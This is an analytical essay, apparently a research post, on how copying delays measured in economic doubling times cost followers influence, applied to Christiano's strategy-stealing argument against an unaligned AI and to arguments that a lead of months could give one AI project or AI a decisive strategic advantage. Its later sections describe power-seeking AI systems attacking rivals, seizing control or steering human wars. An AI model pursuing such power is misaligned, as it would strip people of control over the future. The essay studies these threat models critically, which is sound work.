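# Copying Delays Measured in Economic Doubling Times, and the Share of Influence They Cost

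## Why a delay in copying matters for who shapes the future

When a country, company or other group finds a better way of doing something, its rivals usually copy it after a delay. This copying delay, which economists also call an imitation lag, is the calendar time between the leader's use of a technology or strategy and the follower's equivalent use of it. The follower's loss depends on how much the leader grows during the delay. A follower who is one year late loses less than 3% of its position relative to the leader if the economy doubles every 25 years, but half if the economy doubles every year.

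For most of modern history, economies have grown too slowly for the second case to matter much in practice. It matters more now because some AI developers expect AI to make economies grow many times faster than they do today. It also matters because a well-known argument that people could keep their influence over the future, even if some AI systems are hostile, depends on people copying whatever those systems do.

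### An argument that rests on copying

The argument appears in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it, controls 1% of the world's resources. Humans control the other 99% and have AI systems that do what they want. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources and capabilities as the unaligned AI. If the AI has a plan for gaining more, every group can follow the same plan. All hundred parties then do equally well on average, so the humans should end up with 99% of the influence. They might do better by joining forces to shut the AI down.

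The argument depends on the step where the groups follow the same plan. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. "Stealing" here means imitating. In reply to the commenter Wei Dai, Christiano described it as something to assume for the purpose of an argument, rather than a fact about the world, and treated making it true as a research goal.

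Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* proves the result behind the 99% figure. In the game it describes, each of *n* players picks an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares sum to 1. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world, *X*, that the players do not know. The game is symmetric, so players who trade actions also trade shares. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* whatever *X* is, provided it knows how everyone else chooses their actions.

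In the proof, the majority copies the minority's strategy. It splits into *k* − 1 groups the size of the minority, and each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the minority. By symmetry, the minority and each of these groups expect the same share, so the minority can expect at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* = 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

This requires fairly little of the majority, whose groups need not coordinate with one another or have a good guess about *X*. But the majority is guaranteed only a share in proportion to its size. The guarantee also rises in steps, so a coalition with just under two thirds of the players is guaranteed only half, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games such a coalition can get no more than that. Minorities have no such protection. In another of Taylor's games, the players who choose the most popular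 action split the whole prize. A majority that agrees on a randomly chosen action takes nearly everything, because outsiders can only guess which action it picked.

Taylor saw a difficulty with copying. The best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, so a copier has to copy the method for turning circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from someone else's behavior.

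The argument also leaves out the time it takes to copy a strategy. In Taylor's game, everybody moves once, at the same moment, so groups that copy act together with the party they imitate and lose nothing by copying. Real imitators have to notice that a strategy works, understand it and build whatever it requires, and the leader keeps growing while they do. Christiano's post lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and slow copying is not among them. The nearest remark is a comment by Dai, who says that if time is of the essence, people might steal strategies successfully and still miss most of what they really want. The argument needs a late copy to gain as much as the original, and Dai's comment, which is about what successful copying would be worth, doesn't settle whether it does. The 99% figure therefore depends on the unstated condition that copying is quick compared with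 growth.

### Flexible influence, and why shares matter

Christiano's assumption concerns *flexible* influence, which its holder can decide how to use later. An AI with a fixed goal can devote all its resources to that goal from the first day. People mostly do not yet know what they want the far future to look like, so they need holdings that serve many purposes, such as money, land, computers and a say in institutions. Christiano gives the example of a person asking an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The assumption implies that keeping one's options open in this way is not a large competitive disadvantage.

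Influence here is a party's share of a total. A country that adopts a technology late gets the benefits late, and its people may still live very well. But some things exist only once, such as a particular stretch of land or the rules of a shared institution, and the outcome there depends on each party's resources relative to the others'. If two groups start out equal and one grows eightfold while the other grows sixteenfold, the first is far richer than it was, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to a third.

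Christiano's example uses resources as a rough stand-in for influence. A law or a weapon can give more influence than a fortune, but without something like this approximation we couldn't calculate the share of influence lost to a delay.

### Measuring a delay in doublings

The doubling time, *d*, is the time an economy, or one group's resources, takes to double at its current growth rate. For a steady yearly growth rate *g* (0.07 for 7%), *d* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Tim Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that at 7% a year an economy doubles every decade, so people who become parents at 30 could expect their children to grow up eight times richer than they are. That is three doublings in thirty years, compared with only one at 2.4% a year, which is about the recent American rate.

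Now suppose a neighbouring country adopts the same methods a generation late. Its copying delay, *L*, is thirty years at either rate, but its delay in doublings, *n* = *L*/*d*, is about 1 at the slower rate and about 3 at the faster.

This is why a delay in years alone is a poor measure of lost influence. A follower one year late is 0.04 doublings behind when *d* is 25 years and a whole doubling behind when *d* is one year. Faster growth therefore need not hurt followers, since *n* stays the same if copying speeds up in the same proportion. The leader is the party that adopts first, and the follower is the party that copies. Either may be a country, a bloc, a company, a group of people or an AI system.

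### How fast economies grow now

World output currently doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to an explainer on growth from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts average US growth over the five years to 2025 at 2.4% a year, which gives a doubling time of 29 years.

AI has barely moved these figures so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to compare output with what it would have been without the boom in data centre construction. He estimated that construction alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because most of the equipment is imported. Both numbers measure extra demand, which raises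 the level of output but could vanish if the boom ends. A lasting fall in the doubling time would have to come from productivity. Furman believes a small increase in productivity has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity growth, and think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

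### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists them as percentage points added to yearly growth. The lowest is 0.07, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group, has 0.15, an International Monetary Fund study of Europe has 0.2, and the OECD has 0.4 to 1.3 for the most exposed rich countries. Two other models give much higher figures. One by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh produces growth of about 18% a year if AI can do all human work within twenty years. The other, from the research group Epoch, produces 30%, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect that in the United States within a decade. If added directly to American growth, Acemoglu's figure would shorten the economy's doubling time by less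 than a year, while Epoch's would cut it to under three years.

The top of the range has a basis in economic history and theory. For most of human history, more output fed more people, who did more work and had more ideas. This loop sped up growth until the late nineteenth century, when, according to a 2021 report from Open Philanthropy, birth rates stopped rising with income and the loop ended. Machines that can do human work would restore it, because output can buy more machines. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would add to the acceleration.

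Most economists do not expect this soon. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists and 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, both for 2030 and for 2050. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists gave a median forecast of only 3.5% for the late 2040s, and the AI experts gave 5.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises their reasons, which were largely about friction: electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

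People inside the AI companies tend to forecast higher growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats an earlier suggestion that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect bolder statements, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% "and beyond" and the advice of Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100% a year. They agree that AI's capabilities are exploding, but call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They add that Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. That scenario puts American GDP at $44.4 trillion in 2030, against $34.1 trillion in the modest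 one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026).

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | A one-year delay, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | Recent US average, in Karger and colleagues | 29 years | 0.03 |
| 3.5% | Economists' median for the late 2040s if AI advances rapidly, in Karger and colleagues | 20 years | 0.05 |
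| 4–5% | Baseline for the next 10–15 years, in Moll and Imas | 14–18 years | 0.06–0.07 |
| 10–20% | Possible sustained rate, in Amodei | 4–7 years | 0.14–0.26 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Moll and Imas | 2.6 years | 0.4 |
| 100% | Douglas, as read by Moll and Imas | 1 year | 1 |

The two camps disagree less than the table suggests, because they are partly answering different questions. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next decade and a half and make no argument about 2080 or 2100. The economist Nouriel Roubini forecasts American potential growth of 4% by 2030 and as high as 10% within 25 years, as Sylvia Ma reported in the *South China Morning Post*. That path would fit the sceptics' view at first and the enthusiasts' view later. For the strategy-stealing argument, a late acceleration matters as much as an early one if the contest for influence is still open when it comes.

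National averages can also hide the growth that matters most. Amodei worries that Silicon Valley could become "its own economy running at a different speed" and leave the rest of the world behind. Anyone trying to copy a region like that would have to measure the delay in the region's doubling times, which could be far shorter than the country's.

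## What a fixed delay costs as doubling times fall

### Steady growth

Take two countries that follow the same growth path, except that everything happens in the second one *L* years later. Both double every *d* years. If the leader's output is 1 today, it will be 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years, because *t* years contain *t*/*d* doublings. The follower's output on that date is whatever the leader's was *L* years earlier, which is 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Divide the follower's output by the leader's, and *t* drops out:

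follower's level ÷ leader's level = 2^(−*L*/*d*) = 2^(−*n*)

Each doubling time of delay halves the follower's level relative to the leader's. This ratio does not depend on the time *t*, so the follower is proportionally no further behind after a century than after a decade.

The fraction by which the follower falls short of the leader is 1 − 2^(−*n*). For a range of delays and doubling times it comes to:

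| Doubling time | 1 month late | 6 months late | 1 year late | 5 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 5 years | 1.1% | 6.7% | 13% | 50% |
| 1 year | 5.6% | 29% | 50% | 97% |
| 6 months | 11% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 1 month | 50% | 98.4% | 99.98% | practically all |

The figure of 50% appears in four places because the share of influence lost depends only on the ratio of delay to doubling time. A five-year delay in an economy that doubles every five years reduces influence by the same share as a one-month delay in an economy that doubles every month.

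For short delays, the loss is roughly the growth rate times the delay. A doubling time of 25 years means growth of about 2.8% a year, so a one-year delay causes a loss of a little under 2.8%. Growth five times as fast makes the loss almost five times as large. This proportionality breaks down at around one doubling, because the loss can't exceed 100%. For longer delays, it is easier to compare what followers have left. A follower who loses 97% has 32 times as much left as one who loses 99.9%, although the two losses look similar.

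The American economy's current doubling time is slightly longer than the one in the top row. The fastest forecast in the previous section corresponds to the third row, and the bottom two rows have shorter doubling times than any of those forecasts.

### A switch from slow growth to fast

The formula describes a follower that has always been *L* years behind. Rivals might instead start out equal in a slow economy. One then finds a way to grow much faster, and the other takes *L* years to copy it.

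Call the old doubling time *d*₀ and the new one *d*₁. While the follower is still working out what to do, the leader goes through *L*/*d*₁ doublings. The follower isn't standing still, though. It goes on growing at the old rate and gets through *L*/*d*₀ doublings. After that both grow at the new rate and the ratio between them stops changing. The follower keeps

2^(−*L*(1/*d*₁ − 1/*d*₀))

of the leader's level. Suppose the doubling time falls from 25 years to one year and the follower switches a year late. By then the leader has gone from 1 to 2 and the follower from 1 to 1.03, so the follower has 51% of the leader's level. A year later they stand at 4 and 2.06. Ten years after the leader's switch they stand at 1,024 and 526. The absolute distance between them has grown from about 1 to about 500, and the follower still has 51%.

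The extra percentage point, compared with the 50% in the table, comes from the follower's ordinary growth during its year of waiting. A follower that was already a year behind before the switch also has its earlier 2.7% loss, and the two losses together bring it down to exactly 50%. The correction matters more when the acceleration is mild. If the doubling time falls only from 25 years to five, a follower loses 10.5% from a one-year delay, compared with 13% if it has always been a year behind.

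### The general rule

Growth would probably not jump from one rate to another in a day, and Latham-Proença (2026) derives a rule that works for any path of growth in *Catch-up growth after AI*. The note accompanies a calculator from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and concerns poor countries that adopt AI later than rich ones.

It compares two versions of the same poor country. In the first, AI starts to raise growth straight away. In the second, the country gets the same boost *L* years later. Write *b*(*t*) for the boost, meaning growth over and above what the country would have had anyway. The logarithm of income then rises at the ordinary rate plus *b*(*t*) in the first version, and at the ordinary rate plus *b*(*t* − *L*) in the second. Subtract one from the other and the ordinary rate cancels. Add up the differences since the start, and almost everything else cancels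 too, because the late adopter has by now received every part of the boost that is more than *L* years old. What remains is

ln(prompt adopter's income ÷ late adopter's income) = the sum of *b* over the latest *L* years

Strictly, the log gap is the integral of *b* from *t* − *L* to *t*. Dividing it by ln 2, about 0.69, gives the gap in doublings, so the follower is behind by the number of extra doublings the leader has gone through in the last *L* years.

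Both earlier formulas are special cases. If the boost arrives all at once and stays constant, the sum is the boost times *L*, which is the switching formula. If the follower is late in everything, including ordinary growth, all of the leader's growth in the latest *L* years counts, and the result is 2^(−*L*/*d*).

In Latham-Proença's main scenario, growth in the leading economies rises gradually from 2% to 18% a year over fifteen years, and the poor country follows ten years late. The full boost is 16 percentage points, so the ten-year delay eventually produces a log gap of 1.6, which makes the prompt adopter's income *e*^1.6, or 4.95, times the late adopter's. In year 15, when the leaders' growth stops rising, the ratio is about 2.7 by the note's equations. It doesn't reach 4.95 until year 25, because the late adopter still has most of its own acceleration ahead of it in year 15. A country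 that measured its loss in year 15 would therefore badly underestimate it.

Latham-Proença takes the assumed 18% growth rate from Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation and says it is neither an estimate nor a precise forecast. If machines take over only three quarters of the work people now do, the same method gives growth of 12.1%, and the ten-year delay leaves a ratio of about 2.7 instead of 4.95. If they take over half, growth is 7.7% and the ratio is about 1.8.

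### When the loss compounds

It is easy to picture a late follower falling further and further behind, with each year's loss multiplying the last. Whether this happens depends on how the gap changes over time. By the general rule, the log gap widens at the rate

*b*(*t*) − *b*(*t* − *L*)

which is the leader's growth now minus its growth *L* years ago. Under steady growth the two are equal. A constant delay then gives a constant gap, however long the contest lasts. When growth is rising the expression is positive and the gap widens. It turns negative when growth slows down, which is one way a follower might regain lost share.

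If a follower copies every acceleration with the same delay, a series of accelerations leaves it no further behind than a single jump to the same final growth rate. Suppose the doubling time first falls from 25 years to five, and later from five years to one, and the follower copies each change a year late. The first switch leaves it with 89.5% of the leader's level, and the second leaves it with 57.4% of that, or 51.4% overall. It would keep the same share after a single jump from 25 years to one. Each switch widens the log gap by the increase in the growth rate times the delay *L*, and the increases add up to the final rate minus the first. So long as the delay stays the same and growth doesn't fall back, the log gap can never exceed the latest growth rate times *L*. Under hyperbolic growth, this limit has no ceiling because the growth rate has none.

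A string of inventions works in the same way. Say the leader finds one new method every month, each of which raises its output by 6%, so that its output doubles in a year. The follower copies each method after a year. It always lacks the twelve newest methods, so its output stays at half the leader's however many methods the leader has found. If the leader starts finding a method every fortnight, the follower eventually lacks 26 of them, and its output falls to 22% of the leader's and stays there until the pace of invention changes again.

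Losses do multiply if the delay lengthens, even without any further acceleration. Suppose the leader doubles every year and the follower's delay grows by one month a year. Each year, the follower advances through only eleven months of the leader's history, so it completes eleven twelfths of a doubling while the leader completes a whole one. After 12 years it has lost another factor of two, and after 24 years a factor of four. Its growth looks the same as that of a follower with no delay and a doubling time of about 13 months.

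That example suggests the other way to describe the problem, as a follower's growth rate staying below the leader's. This can happen even if the method itself is easy to copy, for instance when the follower lacks the power supply or the skilled people to use it as widely. Latham-Proença points out that a permanent shortfall of this kind lowers the ceiling on a country's growth, an effect no fixed delay can reproduce. With the growth rates above, a country that could automate only three quarters of its work would grow at 12.1% while the leader grew at 18%. If those rates lasted, its relative position would halve about every twelve years. Within 28 years it would have lost more than it ever would from a ten-year delay in the main scenario, and it would still be falling further behind.

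The length of a copying delay may matter less than whether it is stable. A follower that reliably copies everything after two years loses a large share of influence once, while one that starts six months behind and slips a little further every year loses less at first but ends up with almost no influence.

### From relative levels to shares of influence

A follower's share of the total depends on where it started as well as on how much of the leader's growth it missed. Suppose there are only two parties and their resources simply add up. If the follower began with a share *s* and keeps a fraction *r* of the position it would have had with prompt copying, its new share is

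*sr* ÷ (*sr* + 1 − *s*)

The loss is easier to calculate using odds. A party with 90% of the resources has odds of 9 to 1, and each doubling time of delay halves those odds, first to 4.5 to 1 and then to 2.25 to 1. The shares after a one-year delay are as follows.

| Doubling time | Follower keeps | Share, from 50% | Share, from 90% | Share, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 97% | 49.3% | 89.7% | 9.8% |
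| 5 years | 87% | 46.5% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33.3% | 81.8% | 5.3% |
| 6 months | 25% | 20.0% | 69.2% | 2.7% |
| 1 month | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

At today's growth rates, the effect on shares is even smaller than the 2.7% loss suggests. If two parties start with equal shares, the follower loses 0.7 percentage points to the other. A follower that starts with 90% loses only a quarter of a point. For small delays, the loss in share is about *s*(1 − *s*) times the relative loss, where *s* is the follower's starting share, and this factor is at most a quarter.

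A follower that starts with a large share loses a smaller fraction of it, because the leader has to grow a great deal before it makes up much of the total. After one doubling of delay, a party that started with 90% has lost about a tenth of its share, while one that started with half has lost a third and one that started with 10% has lost nearly half. This matters for Christiano's argument, in which the followers are the majority. The number of followers makes no difference as long as they are all equally late, so nine equal groups that copy a tenth group one year late lose the same combined share as a single follower that starts with 90%.

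A large initial share gives a late party little protection when growth is fast enough. In an economy that doubles every month, a party that was a year late would drop from 90% of influence to 0.2%.

### A gap as a delay times a rate of progress

Economists have used this arithmetic since at least the 1960s, mostly to explain why some countries are poorer than others. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, studied the value of education. They observed that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new methods earlier, and thought this was because they could better judge which methods would be profitable. It made sense for less educated farmers to wait until their neighbours had tried them.

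In Nelson and Phelps's first model, the best available technology improves at a constant rate λ, and the technology in use is the best technology of *w* years ago. The technology in use also improves at rate λ, but its level is *e*^(−λ*w*) times that of the best available. Since λ equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, this is the steady-growth formula again. More schooling shortens *w*, and Nelson and Phelps concluded that education is worth more when technology advances faster. In their models, education would have no value if technology stood still, because a delay would then make no difference.

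Fujiwara and Matsuyama (2020), in *A Technology-Gap Model of Premature Deindustrialization*, apply the same expression to each sector of an economy. They remark that a short delay can do more harm in a sector where productivity grows fast than a long delay does where it grows slowly. In their illustration, productivity grows by 10% a year in agriculture, 6% in manufacturing and 2% in services. A country that is ten years late in services and three and a half years late in the other two ends up 18% below the frontier in services and 30% below it in agriculture. More generally, judging which delays matter requires the growth rate of each sector, because an average for the whole economy could be quite misleading.

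With trade, a country can lose relative position and still become richer. *Technological Determinants of Trade* (Grossman and Helpman, 1995) describes a model by Paul Krugman in which one country is a fixed number of years further behind the technological frontier than another. To make any product, the follower needs *e* raised to the product's rate of technological progress times the difference in delays, multiplied by the labour the leader needs. This ratio stays constant as technology improves. The leader ends up making the products whose technology improves fastest, and a wider gap raises its wages relative to the follower's. But if the gap widens because the leader has moved closer to the frontier, people in the lagging country become richer in real terms because their imports get cheaper.

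### Why the form of copying matters

Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with their first model. They thought it unreasonable that the delay should be the same however profitable the uncopied techniques were. In their second model the follower has no fixed delay. Instead, its technology *A* improves at a speed proportional to its distance from the frontier *T*:

d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*)

A higher φ means faster copying, and again education raises it. If the frontier improves at a steady rate λ, the follower settles down to growing at that rate too, with a level equal to φ/(φ + λ) of the frontier. Faster progress still widens the gap, as in the first model. But it does so much more gently, as a comparison shows. Set φ to 1 per year, so that a technique takes a year on average to arrive:

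| Doubling time of the frontier | Follower keeps, with a fixed one-year delay | Follower keeps, in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 97% | 97% |
| 5 years | 87% | 88% |
| 1 year | 50% | 59% |
| 6 months | 25% | 42% |
| 1 month | 0.02% | 11% |

At the growth rates economists have observed, the two models give almost the same results. But when the frontier doubles every month, the follower in the second model has more than 400 times as much as the follower in the first, because waiting times in the second model vary. Although they average a year, some techniques arrive within weeks and others only after several years. Only the average matters when progress is slow, but when it is very fast, the newest techniques are so much better than the old ones that the few early arrivals make up most of what the follower has. At monthly doublings, the follower in the second model does as well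 as one with a fixed delay of about three months.

The most extreme entries in the first table, in the bottom row, depend heavily on the assumption that nothing arrives early. The middle of the table is much less sensitive to it. A follower there keeps 59% instead of 50%, which is still a serious loss. Nelson and Phelps did not estimate φ, and they called both of their models "excessively simple".

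The second model's equation also applies to the best-known account of trade between countries that invent and countries that imitate. *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) describes a rich North that invents products and a poorer South that learns to make them. The number of products grows at a rate *g*, and each year the South learns to make a fraction μ of the products that only the North can make. The share of products that only the North can make settles at *g*/(*g* + μ), as *Endogenous Product Cycles* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) presents Krugman's result.

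The ratio of products only the North can make to products the South can make too is *g*/μ. This is the rate of innovation, *g*, multiplied by the average time before the South copies a new product, 1/μ years. If the range of products grows by 5% a year and copying takes ten years on average, the ratio is a half, so a third of all products are exclusive to the North. The North's wages relative to the South's rise with this ratio. Relative wages would stay the same if innovation and copying both became ten times faster, but the South's wages would fall relative to the North's if only innovation did.

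Krugman assumed fixed rates of innovation and copying, while Grossman and Helpman let firms determine them. In their model, a Northern firm develops a new product only if it expects enough profit before somebody copies it, and a Southern firm has to pay for the reverse engineering and earn the money back. This changes the results and reverses one of them. A larger Northern workforce lowers the North's relative wage when the rates are fixed, but raises it when they can respond to the size of the workforce.

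Their reversal concerns the size of the workforce and is not direct evidence about a sudden acceleration of growth. But it makes it risky to hold the delay constant in the arithmetic while the growth rate rises 25-fold, because growth that fast would change both the cost of a copy and the value of having one early.

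## The view that a lead of months becomes decisive

While growth is steady, a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader keeps a fixed fraction of the leader's level. This calculation doesn't account for what the leader might do with its advantage. A leader that got far enough ahead could conquer everyone else, or outgrow them until their resources were negligible by comparison. A follower with 30% of the world's resources would then keep them only as long as the leader allowed it.

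Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The definition, which *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes, requires technological and other advantages large enough "to achieve complete world domination". People who want their country to win an AI race rarely use the term. Amodei, for instance, writes of "robust military superiority", which is much weaker, since a country can be stronger than any one rival and still be unable to rule them all.

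### Thirty years of progress in a few months

The best-known argument that a short lead could be decisive is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but argued that there was still at least a 30% chance of a single AI project, or a single AI, gaining the ability to take over the world. He was responding to people who often cited Christiano and expected AI to develop gradually, as industry did, with growth spread over many projects and coalitions forming against any frontrunner. The ability to take over might not be used. A project whose AI did what it wanted could hold back, or help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects, but an unaligned AI inside the leading project might be less restrained.

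Kokotajlo's first claim is that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Kokotajlo quantifies this with Elo ratings from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo roughly estimates that Germany in 1939 was 400 points above Poland, and also 400 points above the entire world of about 1910.

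The second claim applies this to AI. If change runs 10 times faster than in the industrial era, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then. If it runs 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or a little under four months, should be enough.

A lead can be measured in doublings of economic output. If world output doubles every 20 to 30 years, a thirty-year lead is 1 to 1.5 doublings, so the world of thirty years ago produced between 35% and 50% of today's output. A country that produces a quarter of today's output therefore produces 50% to 70% as much as that whole earlier world did. If it could conquer that world, it would need better weapons to do so, because it could not build more weapons than that world could.

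According to *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast by two researchers at the research organisation Forethought, having twice a rival's GDP could also mean having thirty years' more technology, which would be enough for military dominance. That is true only if output and technology keep growing together as they have in the past, and they might not if growth is very fast. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. In that estimate, physical output would double roughly every year without any new technology, because machines would build more machines. A one-year lead in that economy would give a country twice as many tanks as its rival, but not better ones. Binder doesn't expect technology to stand still for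 more than a few doublings. Still, Kokotajlo's argument depends on how fast military technology improves, and the economy's doubling time may be a poor guide to that.

### What the historical cases support

Kokotajlo's most striking evidence is from naval history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. The same happened again with the British battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906. By "obsolete" Kokotajlo means roughly that one ship of the new type could have beaten every ship of the old type combined. If that is right, thirty years is a cautious figure, because a ten-year lead would have been enough at sea. At 100 times the speed, that lead would be five weeks.

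Kokotajlo writes that planes from any year in the twentieth century, in a dogfight against planes from thirty years earlier, would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. But ammunition is a serious limit for anyone fighting the whole world, and governing territory after winning the battles takes large numbers of people or machines on the ground. Colonialism is a stronger example, because technologically advanced countries did take and hold territory. Kokotajlo, who admits to not being a historian, argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

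In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader offers the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as examples of a decisive advantage, because a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others reply that the Spaniards had help from epidemics, captured rulers and many local allies. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could find allies too, by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for any particular number of years. If luck, disease and alliances contributed much of the advantage, the technological lead alone may have been too small to be decisive, and there is no reason to expect luck to come 100 times faster.

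Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a better-documented case, the 1991 Gulf War, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* chapter of Situational Awareness. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks, or fewer, but Aschenbrenner puts its military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. This is strong evidence that a lead of that length can decide a battle between forces of similar size, but weaker evidence about conquest, since the coalition was driving Iraq out of Kuwait and left the Iraqi government in power.

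Aschenbrenner imagines AI compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, and concludes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of normal progress. A six-month lead would equal only five years, much less than the coalition had. Aschenbrenner also says that "mere months" could be decisive, but for a different reason. In a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, a few months could separate AI at about the human level from AI far above it. The better system might then disable a rival's forces by hacking them. This argument depends on such an explosion, whereas Kokotajlo's requires only that industrial history repeat itself faster.

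The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, is the closest thing to a test of a short lead. Commenters in the same reading group disagree about it. One thinks the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs. Another points out that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, had good air defences, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody tried it, so the case is weak evidence for either side, but it's a poor precedent for the view that a lead of a few years in the most powerful weapon leads to control of everything.

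Nuclear weapons raise a harder problem for the historical argument. Most of Kokotajlo's examples come from before 1945. Since then, even a country with a thirty-year lead in ships and aircraft would have had to expect nuclear retaliation from the countries it attacked, so a fairly backward country can deter a much more advanced one. The argument therefore needs a lead large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be enough, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got away. This forecast isn't absurd, but it is about weapons that don't exist, and the history of ironclads and biplanes can't support it.

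A lead in inventing something is also different from a lead in having it. Kokotajlo pictures the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with its tanks built, its pilots trained and its factories running. A project four months ahead in AI research has no such weapons, trained forces or factories to show for its lead. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the best open Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and this hardly matters militarily because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. For a lead of months to be decisive, building and fielding weapons would have to speed up about as much as inventing them. Fully automated factories and armies might achieve that, but today's procurement offices would not.

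### When a lag is longer than an attack

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the question in a form that doesn't depend on historical comparisons. They consider two AI systems that both seek power and develop in the same way, except that one starts later. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the other, and the follower prepares a defence. The time both take to develop cancels out, so the leader wins if

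attack time < lag + defence time

A lag longer than the attack time is enough to make the lead decisive, however quickly the follower can defend itself. In the two philosophers' example, lags run to months while attacks and defences take days. Their illustrative probabilities imply at least a 92% chance that a single AI ends up in control.

Their other examples treat each time as uncertain, with an average and a small spread. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%. If progress makes both AIs ten times faster at preparing but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 3, the defence takes 0.3, and the leader almost always wins. The same lag, harmless before, is now decisive, which illustrates Kokotajlo's second claim. If the lag had also shrunk to a tenth, the outcome would hardly have changed from the first case.

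But we can't tell from the model whether months are enough in reality, because it is built on the assumptions that an attack of this kind exists and that only a prepared defence can stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attackers have the advantage, partly because work on cybersecurity finds that offence is favoured when both sides invest little. The same work suggests that the advantage may shift towards defence as investment grows.

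### How one project could get so far ahead

No country got thirty years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo also has to explain how an AI project could get ahead by the equivalent. He describes a simple model in which the project would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Each project can publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use its own hoard plus everything anyone publishes. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, the leading project hoards 10 and its nearest rival hoards 8. After five years the leader can use 550 ideas and the rival 540. The leader has access to more ideas than anyone else, even though it produced fewer than a tenth of the total. If access to more ideas also speeds up discovery, the gap widens faster.

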